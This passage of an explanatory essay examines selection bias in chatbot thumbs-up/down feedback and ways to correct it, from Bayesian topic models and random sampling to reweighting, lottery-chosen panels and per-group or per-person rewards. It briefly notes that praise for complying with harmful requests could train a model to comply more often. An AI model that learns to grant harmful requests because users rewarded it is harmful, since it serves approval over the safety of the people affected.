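The researchers tested their estimator on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Human annotators had rated every dialogue, and an AI model playing different personas simulated who would leave a rating. The test therefore doesn't show whether real customers meet the assumption.

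### A test with simulated clicks

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, designed a correction specifically for feedback on language models. Their software groups requests with similar meanings into topics, then fits a model with two stages:

clicks in a topic ~ Binomial(answers in the topic, click rate)

thumbs-up in a topic ~ Binomial(clicks in the topic, approval)

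The click rates for all topics come from one Beta distribution, a flexible distribution for proportions, and the approval rates come from another. This pulls the estimates for topics with few clicks towards the overall average. The final figure weights each topic's approval rate by the topic's share of all answers instead of its share of clicks.

This basic version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users click equally often within a topic. Other versions give them separate click rates, which again leaves only two numbers to determine three unknowns. The "informed" version deals with this by adding rough expectations, known as priors, that satisfied users click on about 7% of answers and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to click.

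Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco tested these methods on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored AI answers from 1 to 10. They sampled 20,000 answers and counted scores of 7 or more as satisfying, so the true satisfaction rate was 62.5%. They then simulated the clicks. Satisfied users clicked 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were 1 to 10 times as likely to click.

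| Method | Estimated satisfaction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all clicks | 26.2% | 36.3 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | 24.6 |
| Basic two-stage model | 36.4% | 26.1 |
| Separate click rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, the same in every topic | 84.7% | 22.2 |
| Separate click rates in each topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 32.5 |
| Separate click rates in each topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 7.7 |
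| One satisfaction rate and one pair of click rates for everything | 37.1% | 25.4 |

The models with weak priors missed by 22 to 33 points. The researchers also varied how much more often dissatisfied users could click:

| Dissatisfied users click at most | Error of the average of all clicks | Error of the informed model |
|---|---|---|
| As often as satisfied users | 2.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 points | 4.4 points |
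| 10 times as often | 36.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 points | 12.9 points |

The paper's abstract gives the simple average's error as 25 to 43 points, which doesn't match these detailed results. When satisfaction had no effect on clicking, the informed model did worse than no correction, because its priors are built on there being such an effect.

The informed model also started from an unusually good prior, 7%, which is the midpoint of the simulated range. The test shows that a company can estimate satisfaction reasonably well if it already knows roughly how satisfaction affects clicking.

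Morandi and Viswanathan suggest getting this knowledge from a dashboard. The company assumes that half of the answers satisfy users, so satisfied users' click rate is twice the number of thumbs-up per answer. The ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up then shows how much more often dissatisfied users click. For all three chatbots in the opening example, this gives a click rate of 1.6% for both satisfied and dissatisfied users, which implies 50% satisfaction. The method gives about 50% for any thumbs data because it starts by assuming 50% satisfaction.

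The researchers argue that their priors are wide enough to accommodate the error if the true satisfaction rate is between 30% and 70%. Their test case fell within that range, but a chatbot that satisfies users 80% or 90% of the time would not.

They recommend setting the priors once and keeping them until the feedback screen changes. A company could then detect changes in satisfaction, as long as users' clicking habits stay the same. But if newcomers click thumbs-up more freely than earlier users did, the company will mistake their arrival for a rise in satisfaction.

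The informed model at least estimates its uncertainty realistically. In 50 further simulations, its 95% interval contained the true value every time, but was typically 40 points wide. The basic model's interval was typically 6 points wide and never contained the true value. In the main test, the two models fitted the observed clicks about equally well, so a company couldn't have told which was better by checking the fit.

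Several other features limit how well the test's results apply to real chatbots. The test used GPT-4's scores in place of users' opinions, and the software discarded about half of the answers because they didn't fit any topic. The simulated users also clicked on 17% of answers, far more than the 0.6% of turns that Google's developers rated. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a real system where the correction raised estimated quality from 34% to 83%, but there was no independent measure of quality, so the example shows only how much the correction can change the estimate.

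The strata are topics, not groups of people, so the method can't separate early users from newcomers who ask about the same topics but judge answers differently. The researchers also designed, but did not test, alarms for changes in the mix of topics, changes in approval within a topic, and new topics. An influx of people who ask the usual questions might trigger the approval alarm, but the company wouldn't know whether satisfaction, clicking habits or the users themselves had changed.

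### Why more clicks don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of an average based on incomplete data:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of judgements recorded, σ is the standard deviation of all judgements, and ρ is the correlation between a judgement and whether it is recorded. For the first chatbot, f is 1.6%, σ is 0.4 and ρ is about −0.10. The square root is about 7.8, so even this small correlation makes recorded approval 30 points too low.

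A random sample of two answers would typically have about the same error, since σ² / error² = 0.16 / 0.09, or about 1.8. If the chatbot gave a billion answers and received 16 million clicks at the same rates, the average of those clicks would still be only about as accurate as the average of two random answers. The extra clicks would shrink the margin of error, which would make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

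Even a tiny correlation can reduce accuracy this much in a large population. Meng used a survey about the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) explains that researchers can't estimate this correlation from the respondents alone and need a reliable figure from another source.

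Official vaccination records provided such a figure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared them with three surveys of American adults:

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
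| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey, run by Ipsos, was the most accurate, and its 95% interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly chosen postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

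Demographic weights did not solve the problem. All three surveys adjusted for age and gender, and the Census survey also adjusted for education and race, yet its estimate was still 14 points too high. The people who answered probably differed from people of the same age, gender, education and race who didn't. The same could happen with thumbs data, especially since demographic traits explain so little of individual raters' preferences.

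A company might accept an inaccurate estimate of satisfaction if the trend were right. *Who's in Charge?* treats trends in the thumbs data from Claude as informative even though the raters selected themselves. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues from the Facebook survey's side, argues that Meng's correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. It also points out that the correlation can increase without any change in how people enter the sample.

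That defence works only if the habits of the people who respond stay the same. If the first chatbot's satisfaction rose from 80% to 90% with unchanged click rates, recorded approval would rise from 50% to 69%, which is the right direction but nearly twice the true change. But if newcomers arrived and dissatisfied users became only twice as likely to click as satisfied ones, recorded approval would rise from 50% to 60% even if satisfaction fell from 80% to 75%. Trends in thumbs data are therefore least reliable when a product's users are changing.

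### Asking a random sample

A company can avoid relying on volunteers by choosing answers at random and asking the people who received them to judge them. If 80% of answers satisfy users and all 400 people asked reply, the estimate will typically be within about 2 percentage points of the true figure. The Axios-Ipsos survey's accuracy suggests that careful recruitment can work in practice, though its panel answered questions about vaccination, not chatbots.

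Some people will ignore the request, and they may be less satisfied or just busier than those who reply. If 30% reply and 80% of them are satisfied, satisfaction across the whole sample could be from 24% to 94%. If 90% reply, with the same share satisfied, the range narrows to 72% to 82%. Getting more of a small sample to answer is therefore usually more useful than sending the same request to many more people.

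A company could first ask for feedback without paying, then offer money to a random selection of users who didn't reply, so that their answers represent the rest of the non-responders. Paid participants might rush or try to please the company, though. If anyone can volunteer for the payment, the respondents are self-selected again.

Researchers can also run longer studies. In a trial that OpenAI describes, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and reported on their loneliness and emotional dependence, among other things. But people willing to join a month-long trial may not be typical users.

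The company also has to decide whether to average over answers or over users. A random sample of answers still gives heavy users more influence because they receive more answers. If the company wants to average over users, it should choose users at random and ask each one about a single answer they received.

A small random sample can also make the thumbs data more useful. If the sample shows that 80% of the first chatbot's answers satisfy users, the company can calculate that satisfied users click at a rate of 0.8% / 80% = 1% and dissatisfied users at 0.8% / 20% = 4%. The company could use these rates, calculated separately for newcomers and long-standing users, to correct the much larger set of clicks. It would need to repeat the sample regularly because the rates can change with the product and its users.

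### Reading satisfaction from later messages

People who never leave a rating may still reveal what they think in conversation. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, studied 8,880 customer-support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated only 6% of them. They used GPT-4.1 to estimate satisfaction from all the transcripts. The average was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the rated conversations.

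This suggests that the silent customers were less satisfied, the opposite of what Morandi and Viswanathan assume in their priors. A company that used those priors could make its estimate worse. However, Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs and used its software, and people who contact customer support differ from ordinary chatbot users.

GPT-4.1's scores correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings in 385 conversations. In 83 of them, the two differed by at least 2 points on the five-point scale. Nobody could check the scores for silent customers, who may express themselves differently from those who leave ratings.

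Detecting dissatisfaction with a chatbot may be harder still. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could tell from a user's next message that the previous answer had dissatisfied them. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the dissatisfying answers. The models were scored on the share of messages they flagged that did follow a dissatisfying answer, averaged over looser and stricter cut-offs for flagging. Guessing would score 17.8%, and the best model scored about 33%.

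A dissatisfied user doesn't always complain. One person who had asked for an Instagram profile text replied only "SHORTER", which is hard to recognise as dissatisfaction without seeing the earlier request. Including the user's next message also did little to improve the score of one of the best models, which was 32% from the chatbot's answer alone.

Many messages contain no usable evidence of what the user thought of the answer. When Nam and colleagues labelled developers' reactions to a coding assistant, they used "cannot judge" if someone pasted in a new error without comment or changed the subject. If a conversation ends after one answer, there is no later message to label, and the user may have left because the answer was perfect or because it was useless. If satisfied people are more likely to leave without comment, these judgements are also missing not at random.

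Even human readers may disagree about the quality of an interaction. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* explains that Chatterji and colleagues used users' next messages to label the quality of ChatGPT interactions as good, bad or unknown. In a check on 149 conversations, human annotators' agreement on quality was only 0.13, where 0 is chance, according to a critique on Thoughtful Technologist. But requests for information or advice scored higher than requests for a task on both the automatic labels and direct user feedback, according to a passage quoted by National Review. Averages over many conversations can be informative even if individual labels are unreliable.

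Recognising explicit feedback is easier than judging satisfaction. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Their agreement on whether a message contained feedback was 0.70, and they found feedback in more than half of the messages. Automatic detection was much less reliable. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

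Praise can also be a poor guide to what a company should reward. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the model to do something harmful, and users encouraged it when it complied. A model trained on that praise could learn to comply with such requests more often.

The same researchers tested implicit feedback as a training signal. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or working from the original request alone, and trained two small models on the results. With WildChat data, including the complaint raised the score of one model, Vicuna-7B, from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of short questions. It lowered the model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. The model had scored 26.0 on WildBench before this training. The researchers concluded that implicit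 feedback helps in understanding users but is a noisy training signal.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the evaluation may be at fault. They had AI models revise answers from real conversations, both with and without access to the user's complaint. Including the complaint raised the share of revisions that dealt with the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision based on the complaint dealt with the problem, an AI judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

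The earlier study also used AI judges, so it may have underestimated the value of complaints. But the reply has a similar weakness, because it used an AI model to decide whether each revision had fixed the problem. On real conversations, that model's agreement with human annotators was only 0.24.

Developers can also train on later messages without first labelling them as positive or negative. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), researchers compare how probable each word of an answer is with and without the user's next message in view:

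training signal for a word = log(probability given the next message) − log(probability without it)

Follow-up messages can provide feedback from users who never click thumbs up or down. If a user asks for "yes or no", gets a full sentence and complains, the model should assign the unwanted words a lower probability when the complaint is included in its input. Training then makes the model less likely to produce those words even without the complaint. However, people who write many follow-ups still supply more of the data.

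Some complaints reflect one person's needs rather than a general fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% passed. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. If more vegans started using the chatbot, such complaints would become more common even if the recipes stayed the same and nobody changed their mind.

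## What happens when training data are reweighted or split by group?

A company can use weights to correct an estimate of satisfaction, but it can also apply them in training, so that some raters' judgements influence the model more than others'. Alternatively, it can split raters into groups and learn a separate reward function for each. Either way, it has to decide whom the model should represent. Liu and colleagues consider this choice the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model.

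### What a weight does in training

To apply post-stratification in training, developers multiply the usual penalty for each comparison by a weight, w, for the rater's stratum:

weighted penalty = −w × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where w = target share / share of the data

Suppose a company asks 1,000 raters, 900 early users and 100 late users, to each compare a warm answer with a plain one. It wants each group to count for half, so it gives each early rater a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each late rater a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

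If 40% of the early raters and 65% of the late raters choose the warm answer, it gets 42.5% of the raw vote and 52.5% of the weighted vote. Weighting moves the reward gap from −0.30 to +0.10. With τ = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, the trained model would give the warm answer 73% of the time instead of 5%.

The price is that 100 people now supply half of the evidence. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish converts weighted data into the number of equally weighted raters that would carry the same information:

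effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

| Late raters among 1,000 | Weight of an early rater | Weight of a late rater | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.71 | 1.67 | 840 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 5 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 50 | 40 |

In the example, the weighted vote of 52.5% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for the raw vote. At τ = 0.1, an error of that size makes a large difference to how the model should behave. It should give the warm answer 50% of the time if the true figure is 50%, but 88% of the time if the true figure is 55%.

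Weighting helps only if it removes more error from bias than it adds from noise. With these 1,000 raters and a nearly even split, the two groups would have to differ by more than about 5 points for weighting to reduce the typical error. With 100,000 raters in the same proportions, a difference of about half a point would be enough, because there would be less noise.

The weights also go out of date when the mix of raters changes. If the number of late raters grew from 100 to 300 of the 1,000 and the company kept the old weights, late raters would count for 79% of the total weight instead of 50%.

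Another problem with reweighting is that its effect on a large neural network can fade during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a network early on, but that they matter less after repeated passes through the data if the network can fit every example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later developed a theory to explain this.

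Intuitively, weights matter when raters' judgements conflict, so they should have little effect on a network that can fit every rater's judgements. If early and late raters disagree about the same pair of answers, no single reward can match them all, and the weights keep their effect. But ordinary users mostly judge answers that nobody else has seen, and a large reward model could memorise those judgements whatever their weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) discusses stopping training early. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, partly restores the weights' effect, but they object that nobody knows how much regularisation would produce the intended weighting.

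### Copying the judgements of missing raters

Developers can get a similar result by copying judgements, so that each judgement from a rater with a weight of 2 appears twice in the data. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this on 3,000 tweets that people had already labelled for offensive language and hate speech. Their method, PAIR, multiplies all the weights by a constant and rounds each result to a whole number, which is the number of copies.

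The researchers imagined a population made up equally of people who are slow to take offence and people who are quick to. They simulated each type's labels by lowering or raising the real share of "offensive" labels by between 5 and 30 percentage points. They then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Labels per tweet from people slow to take offence | Labels per tweet from people quick to take offence |
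|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

For offensive language, copying improved the model's calibration, meaning how close its predicted probability came to the real share of people who had called a tweet offensive. With the unbalanced data, the calibration error grew as the two types differed more, but with PAIR it stayed close to the error for the representative data. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts only yes-or-no predictions, was much the same for all four datasets.

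A test of accuracy can fail to detect this problem. Suppose 50% of the first type and 70% of the second call a tweet offensive. The population figure is 60%, and the larger unbalanced dataset gives 55%. Both lead to the prediction "offensive", so accuracy doesn't change. But if these percentages were for choices between two answers, the reward gap would fall by about half, from 0.41 to 0.20. Developers often test a reward model by counting how often it scores the chosen answer higher, and that test wouldn't detect the difference either.

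PAIR did not clearly help with hate speech, which made up only 16.7% of the labels. Over part of the range, even the representative data gave worse calibration than the other three datasets, so the test may have been too noisy for such a rare label. PAIR did help on the tweets that divided people most, which 40% to 60% of them had labeled as hate speech. These tweets are the closest equivalent to the evenly split pairs for which a change of raters matters most.

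Copied labels add no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 labels per tweet in the corrected data have an effective sample size of 8, fewer than the 9 labels the simulated raters gave. The simulation also made correction easier, because the two types of rater accounted for all the systematic disagreement and the researchers knew each rater's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used to set the weights are related to the judgements, and that these traits are hard to identify in advance.

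### Choosing a panel by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used real judgements. Sortition means selection by lottery, which is how organisers choose the members of a citizens' assembly. The researchers took the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons, who came from many countries, and tried to make them represent American adults.

The quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. An algorithm then designed a lottery among panels of 145 people, the largest size that could meet all the quotas. It made the smallest chance any person had of being selected as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which protects people with rare combinations of traits from near-certain exclusion.

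The researchers used the lottery in two ways. They drew one panel and trained only on its members' comparisons. Separately, they kept everyone and weighted each comparison:

weight of a comparison = rater's chance of selection / rater's number of comparisons

The division stops prolific raters from counting more than others, and the panel's members also counted equally. For comparison, the researchers trained on all the raw data and on PRISM's own representative US sample of 230 people. They applied direct preference optimisation to Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

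To test the results they used a "constitution" of 75 principles, which about 1,000 broadly representative Americans had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The table shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average:

| Training data | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
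| Panel of 145 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

Training on data from a chosen panel worked better than weighting the data, which worked only slightly better than using the raw data. Among the largest models, the one trained on panel data beat the raw-data model in 61.8% of direct comparisons. The one trained on weighted data beat the raw-data model in 52.0%, where 50% would be a tie.

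Better representation probably doesn't explain the panel's lead over weighting. The researchers prove that the panel's training loss, averaged over every panel the lottery could draw, equals the weighted loss, so both methods target the same population. The lead may come from the particular 145 people chosen, since the researchers drew only one panel. It could also come from the size of the dataset, but they didn't test this by training a model on 145 raters picked without quotas.

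The number of repetitions also differed. Every model received the same number of training steps, so each of the panel's 5,737 comparisons appeared about 20 times, while each of the 57,750 in the full dataset appeared twice. In a further test, the researchers shortened training on the two small datasets until all the models had moved equally far from their starting point. The models' order stayed the same and the gaps between them shrank slightly, but each of the panel's comparisons still appeared about 12 times.

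Even the 2-point advantage of weighting can't be attributed to demographics alone, because the study changed two things at once. The weighted model gave every rater equal weight before applying the selection chances, whereas the unweighted model gave every comparison equal weight, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence.

The panel standing in for Americans matched US proportions for religion or age, but only 56 of its 145 members took part from the United States, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. It still beat PRISM's US sample in 57.6% of comparisons on a test built from American principles. Perhaps nationality matters little for principles this general, or perhaps GPT-5.2 judged answers on general quality rather than American values, which would undermine the comparison. No human judges checked its judgments. The confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either way reflect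 variation between questions, not between panels or training runs.

To use this method, a company would need to know all seven traits for every rater, which ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down data do not include. When the mix of raters changes, the company can rerun the lottery with the same quotas. To represent its own users rather than American adults, it would have to change the quotas to match them.

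### A separate reward for each group

Weighting still produces a single reward model that compromises between groups. To test how the mix of groups affects that compromise, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They trained reward models on various mixes of the two groups' preferences and measured how well each model predicted each group's choices.

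| Majority to minority in the training data | Majority's choices predicted | Minority's choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already occurred when one group was twice the size of the other. Again, the damage might not show up in overall accuracy. If a company tested the model trained on the 10-to-1 mix on raters in the same mix, it would find about 69% accuracy, the same as for the model trained on equal groups.

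The researchers' alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, trains several reward models. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. The method doesn't require anyone's age or joining date, but it requires a record of which judgements came from the same person, and someone has to choose the number of groups. With 60 simulated users in two distinct groups, it sorted every user correctly after four rounds, though real users would rarely divide so clearly.

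The chat model then learns to maximise the lowest of the groups' scores:

minimum over groups of (average reward for that group) − τ × KL(new model, starting model)

In one test, the MaxMin-RLHF model's answers beat the starting model's 60.0% of the time by the second group's standards. For a model trained on a single reward, the figure was 52.0% when the groups were equal in size and 45.1% when the second group was outnumbered 10 to 1. The 52.0% figure is probably the fairer comparison, since the MaxMin-RLHF model also seems to have learned from equal groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so the 8-point difference could easily be chance.

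Preference data also don't determine the zero point of each group's reward scale. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would leave the gaps between those rewards, and so the fit to the data, unchanged, but it could change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to set the zero points some other way.

The groups' shares don't appear in this objective, so in principle a change in the mix doesn't change the target. But the method still has to learn what a small group wants from little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested this in *SharedRep-RLHF* with simulated raters of film reviews. The majority wanted short texts, and the minority wanted texts that were mainly positive but also short. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, its average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell by 12%, from 0.673 to 0.590. A model trained on the minority's true preferences would have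 scored 0.808.

Their own method learns features of answers from all the raters together, then weights those features separately for each group. With this method, the minority's score fell by only about 5%, from 0.725 to 0.687. It works because the groups have something in common, in this case a preference for short texts. On mathematics problems, sharing features helped when the minority made up 10% of raters or less, but hurt when it made up 15% or 20%.

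*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for protecting the worst-off group without separate reward models. Throughout training, the method raises the weight of whichever group the model currently fits worst, adjusting for group size. In tests on opinion data from groups around the world, it improved results for the worst-performing groups.

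This version needs a group label on every comparison and adds that label to the prompt. A chatbot trained this way would therefore need a known or guessed group label for each user. The method doesn't protect new kinds of users until someone labels them.

A model can also fit a group's feedback badly while still serving that group well. In the earlier example, where early users choose the better answer 80% of the time and newcomers 60%, the lowest possible average penalty is 0.50 for the early users and 0.67 for the newcomers. Even a perfect model would fit the newcomers worse, so the method would keep favouring them because their choices are less consistent. Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst-off group may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between protecting that group and maintaining average performance. *MPO* (2025) describes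 MaxMin-RLHF as computationally demanding and prone to unstable training.

### Answers in proportion to the population

Another approach is to accept that people disagree and give each answer about as often as people want it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do this without group labels or even rater IDs. For each answer, they find the comparison in which it does worst. The percentage of raters who choose it there is an upper limit on the number whose favourite it is, because those people would choose it in every comparison. The model then gives answers in proportion to these limits:

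probability of an answer = its lowest percentage / sum of all the answers' lowest percentages

In the earlier example with three answers, early users prefer plain to warm to gushing, and later users prefer warm to gushing to plain. If early users supply 70% of the judgements, the lowest percentages are 70 for plain, 30 for warm and 0 for gushing. If they supply 60%, the lowest percentages are 60, 40 and 0. A 10-point change in the mix therefore changes the model's behaviour by 10 points. The same change would make a standard reward model switch its top score from the plain answer to the warm one.

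Pairwise comparisons don't always show what people like best. Suppose half of all raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is then a tie, so the formula gives each answer a third of the time, although B is nobody's favourite. The data would look the same if all six rankings were equally common. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on such comparisons can completely avoid this kind of error.

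Proportionality also lowers approval. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the proportional method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard RLHF. But standard RLHF never recommended some people's favourite films, while the proportional method recommended every film at a rate at least about half its share of fans. A setting in the proportional method adjusts it gradually between these two results. When the researchers trained a language model on style preferences, the difference was much smaller, with win rates of 84.0% for the proportional method and 84.8% for direct preference optimisation.

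In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) object to giving answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, always giving the first leaves 49% unhappy all the time, while giving each in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

A more basic limitation for a company whose raters are changing is that the method uses no information about the raters, so it treats their mix as that of the population. If heavy users supply 70% of the comparisons, the model will reflect their preferences 70% of the time, however few of them there are. The company could weight the comparisons first, but it would then need the information about raters that the method was designed to do without.

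### A reward for each person

Barreto and colleagues' own solution is to learn what each person likes:

reward for a person = sum over features of (how much the person values the feature) × (how strongly the answer has it)

The model learns the features from everyone's comparisons, without anyone having to name them. Training requires only an anonymous ID linking each rater's judgements. For a new user, the features stay fixed and the model estimates only how much that person values each one.

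The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested this with simulated users who liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After seeing 10 comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. The researchers also used existing reward models as the users, a rougher substitute for real people. Personalisation matched or beat a shared reward in most of those cases.

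Their theory also bears on heavy users. With m raters who each give n judgements, the uncertainty about how well a reward model will work for the whole population behaves roughly like this:

uncertainty² ∝ (1 / m) × (variation within a rater / n + variation between raters)

More judgements from the same people shrink only the first term in the brackets. For a fixed number of judgements, it is best to get one each from as many people as possible, which is nearly the opposite of what thumbs data provide.

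A personal reward doesn't depend on group shares, so an influx of newcomers wouldn't change the rewards of existing users. It is harder to give the newcomers their own rewards. If they care about something that no earlier rater cared about, the model may have no feature for it. Many of them would also take a long time to supply even 10 judgements. Google's developers rated 0.6% of their coding assistant's turns, and at that rate 10 judgements would take about 1,700 turns. Until then the company has to give newcomers a default reward, which is an average over other people.

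Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes a more modest adjustment, which handles this waiting period gracefully. It keeps one reward model and corrects only for how each person uses the rating scale:

person's rating = slope × reward + offset

A generous rater has a high offset, and a rater who uses the whole scale has a steep slope. Each rater's estimates start near the average for all raters and move towards that rater's own pattern as ratings accumulate. Estimating an offset and slope for each rater reduced the typical prediction error on PRISM's 100-point ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, and most of the improvement came from the offsets.

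This correction could stop a company from mistaking the arrival of generous raters for an improvement in its answers. It can't account for disagreement about which answer is better, because when the slope is positive, the answer that scores highest for one person scores highest for everyone. The model picked the preferred answer in 68.3% of pairs both before and after the correction.

Raj also checked whether corrections by demographic group could replace the individual corrections. Of six traits, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to the offsets, and it explained 1.8% of their variation. Weights based on these traits would leave nearly all of the differences in generosity uncorrected.

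## Should AI companies reweight the feedback, split it or leave it alone?

A company that reweights its preference data needs a target population, which it can't derive from the data. Someone has to decide whose feedback should count and how much, and that value judgement can change which answer the model learns to give.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel with a neighbour. One answer supports the user, while a more balanced one also explains how the neighbour might see things. Among heavy users, who make up 10% of users and send half of the messages, 30% prefer the supportive answer. The share is 60% among other users, 65% among people who will join over the next year, and 35% among the rest of the public.

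| Whose judgements count | Make-up of the target | Prefer the supportive answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current users, once each | 10% heavy users, 90% others | 57% | Supportive |
| Current users, by activity | 50% heavy users, 50% others | 45% | Balanced |
| Expected users in a year | 5% heavy users, 45% other current users, 50% newcomers | 61% | Supportive |
| General public | 20% current users, 20% future newcomers, 60% everyone else | 45% | Balanced |
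| People affected | Neighbours of users | 20% | Balanced |
| Experts | Professional mediators | 25% | Balanced |

With τ = 0.1 and a neutral starting model, a company that counts each current user once would get a model that gives the supportive answer 94% of the time. If it weighted the same users by activity, the model would give that answer 12% of the time.

### The case for each target

Counting each current user once gives equal weight to everyone who relies on the product, but it also gives someone who tried the chatbot once as much weight as someone who depends on it daily. Current users are also the people whom the existing product suited or who heard about it early. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of OpenAI's early users in the study came from a waitlist that began with company employees, which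 tilted the group towards the employees' networks.

Counting by activity gives every answer equal weight, which makes sense if the company wants as many answers as possible to satisfy the person who asked. But heavy use does not prove that a product is good for people. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a business might want a model that maximises the time people spend on its platform, which those people may not want. If a model kept some users talking for longer, counting by activity would also give those users more influence over the next model.

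A company with a fast-growing product has good reason to predict what future users will prefer, because many of the people who will use its next model have not joined yet. It can't ask them, so its newest users are a reasonable stand-in, but their preferences may change as they gain experience. The prediction can also make itself come true if a model designed for one kind of newcomer attracts more of them.

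The general public has its strongest claim to decide how a chatbot behaves when that behavior affects society as a whole, as political persuasion can, and a weaker claim to decide how long an answer about a spreadsheet should be. A company with users worldwide must also choose which public to represent. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* used American adults as its public, but more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English.

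Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that only people who use ChatGPT can give feedback through its interface, so the neighbour in the example may suffer from bad advice but cannot rate it. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. This is difficult partly because the people affected change with every request. Their interests can also conflict with the user's for good reason. For example, a landlord might dislike an accurate answer about tenants' rights that a tenant needs.

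Experts are the best judges of whether an answer is correct. A mediator may also know which advice tends to settle a quarrel, but not whether a particular user wants advice or comfort. And experts disagree with one another, as the dietitians and psychologists did.

No target is best for every question. It seems reasonable to rely on experts for facts, on users for tone and format, and on the public and the people affected for harm to others. But the neighbour question involves all three, so the company would still have to decide which matters most.

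### Whose preferences companies say they use

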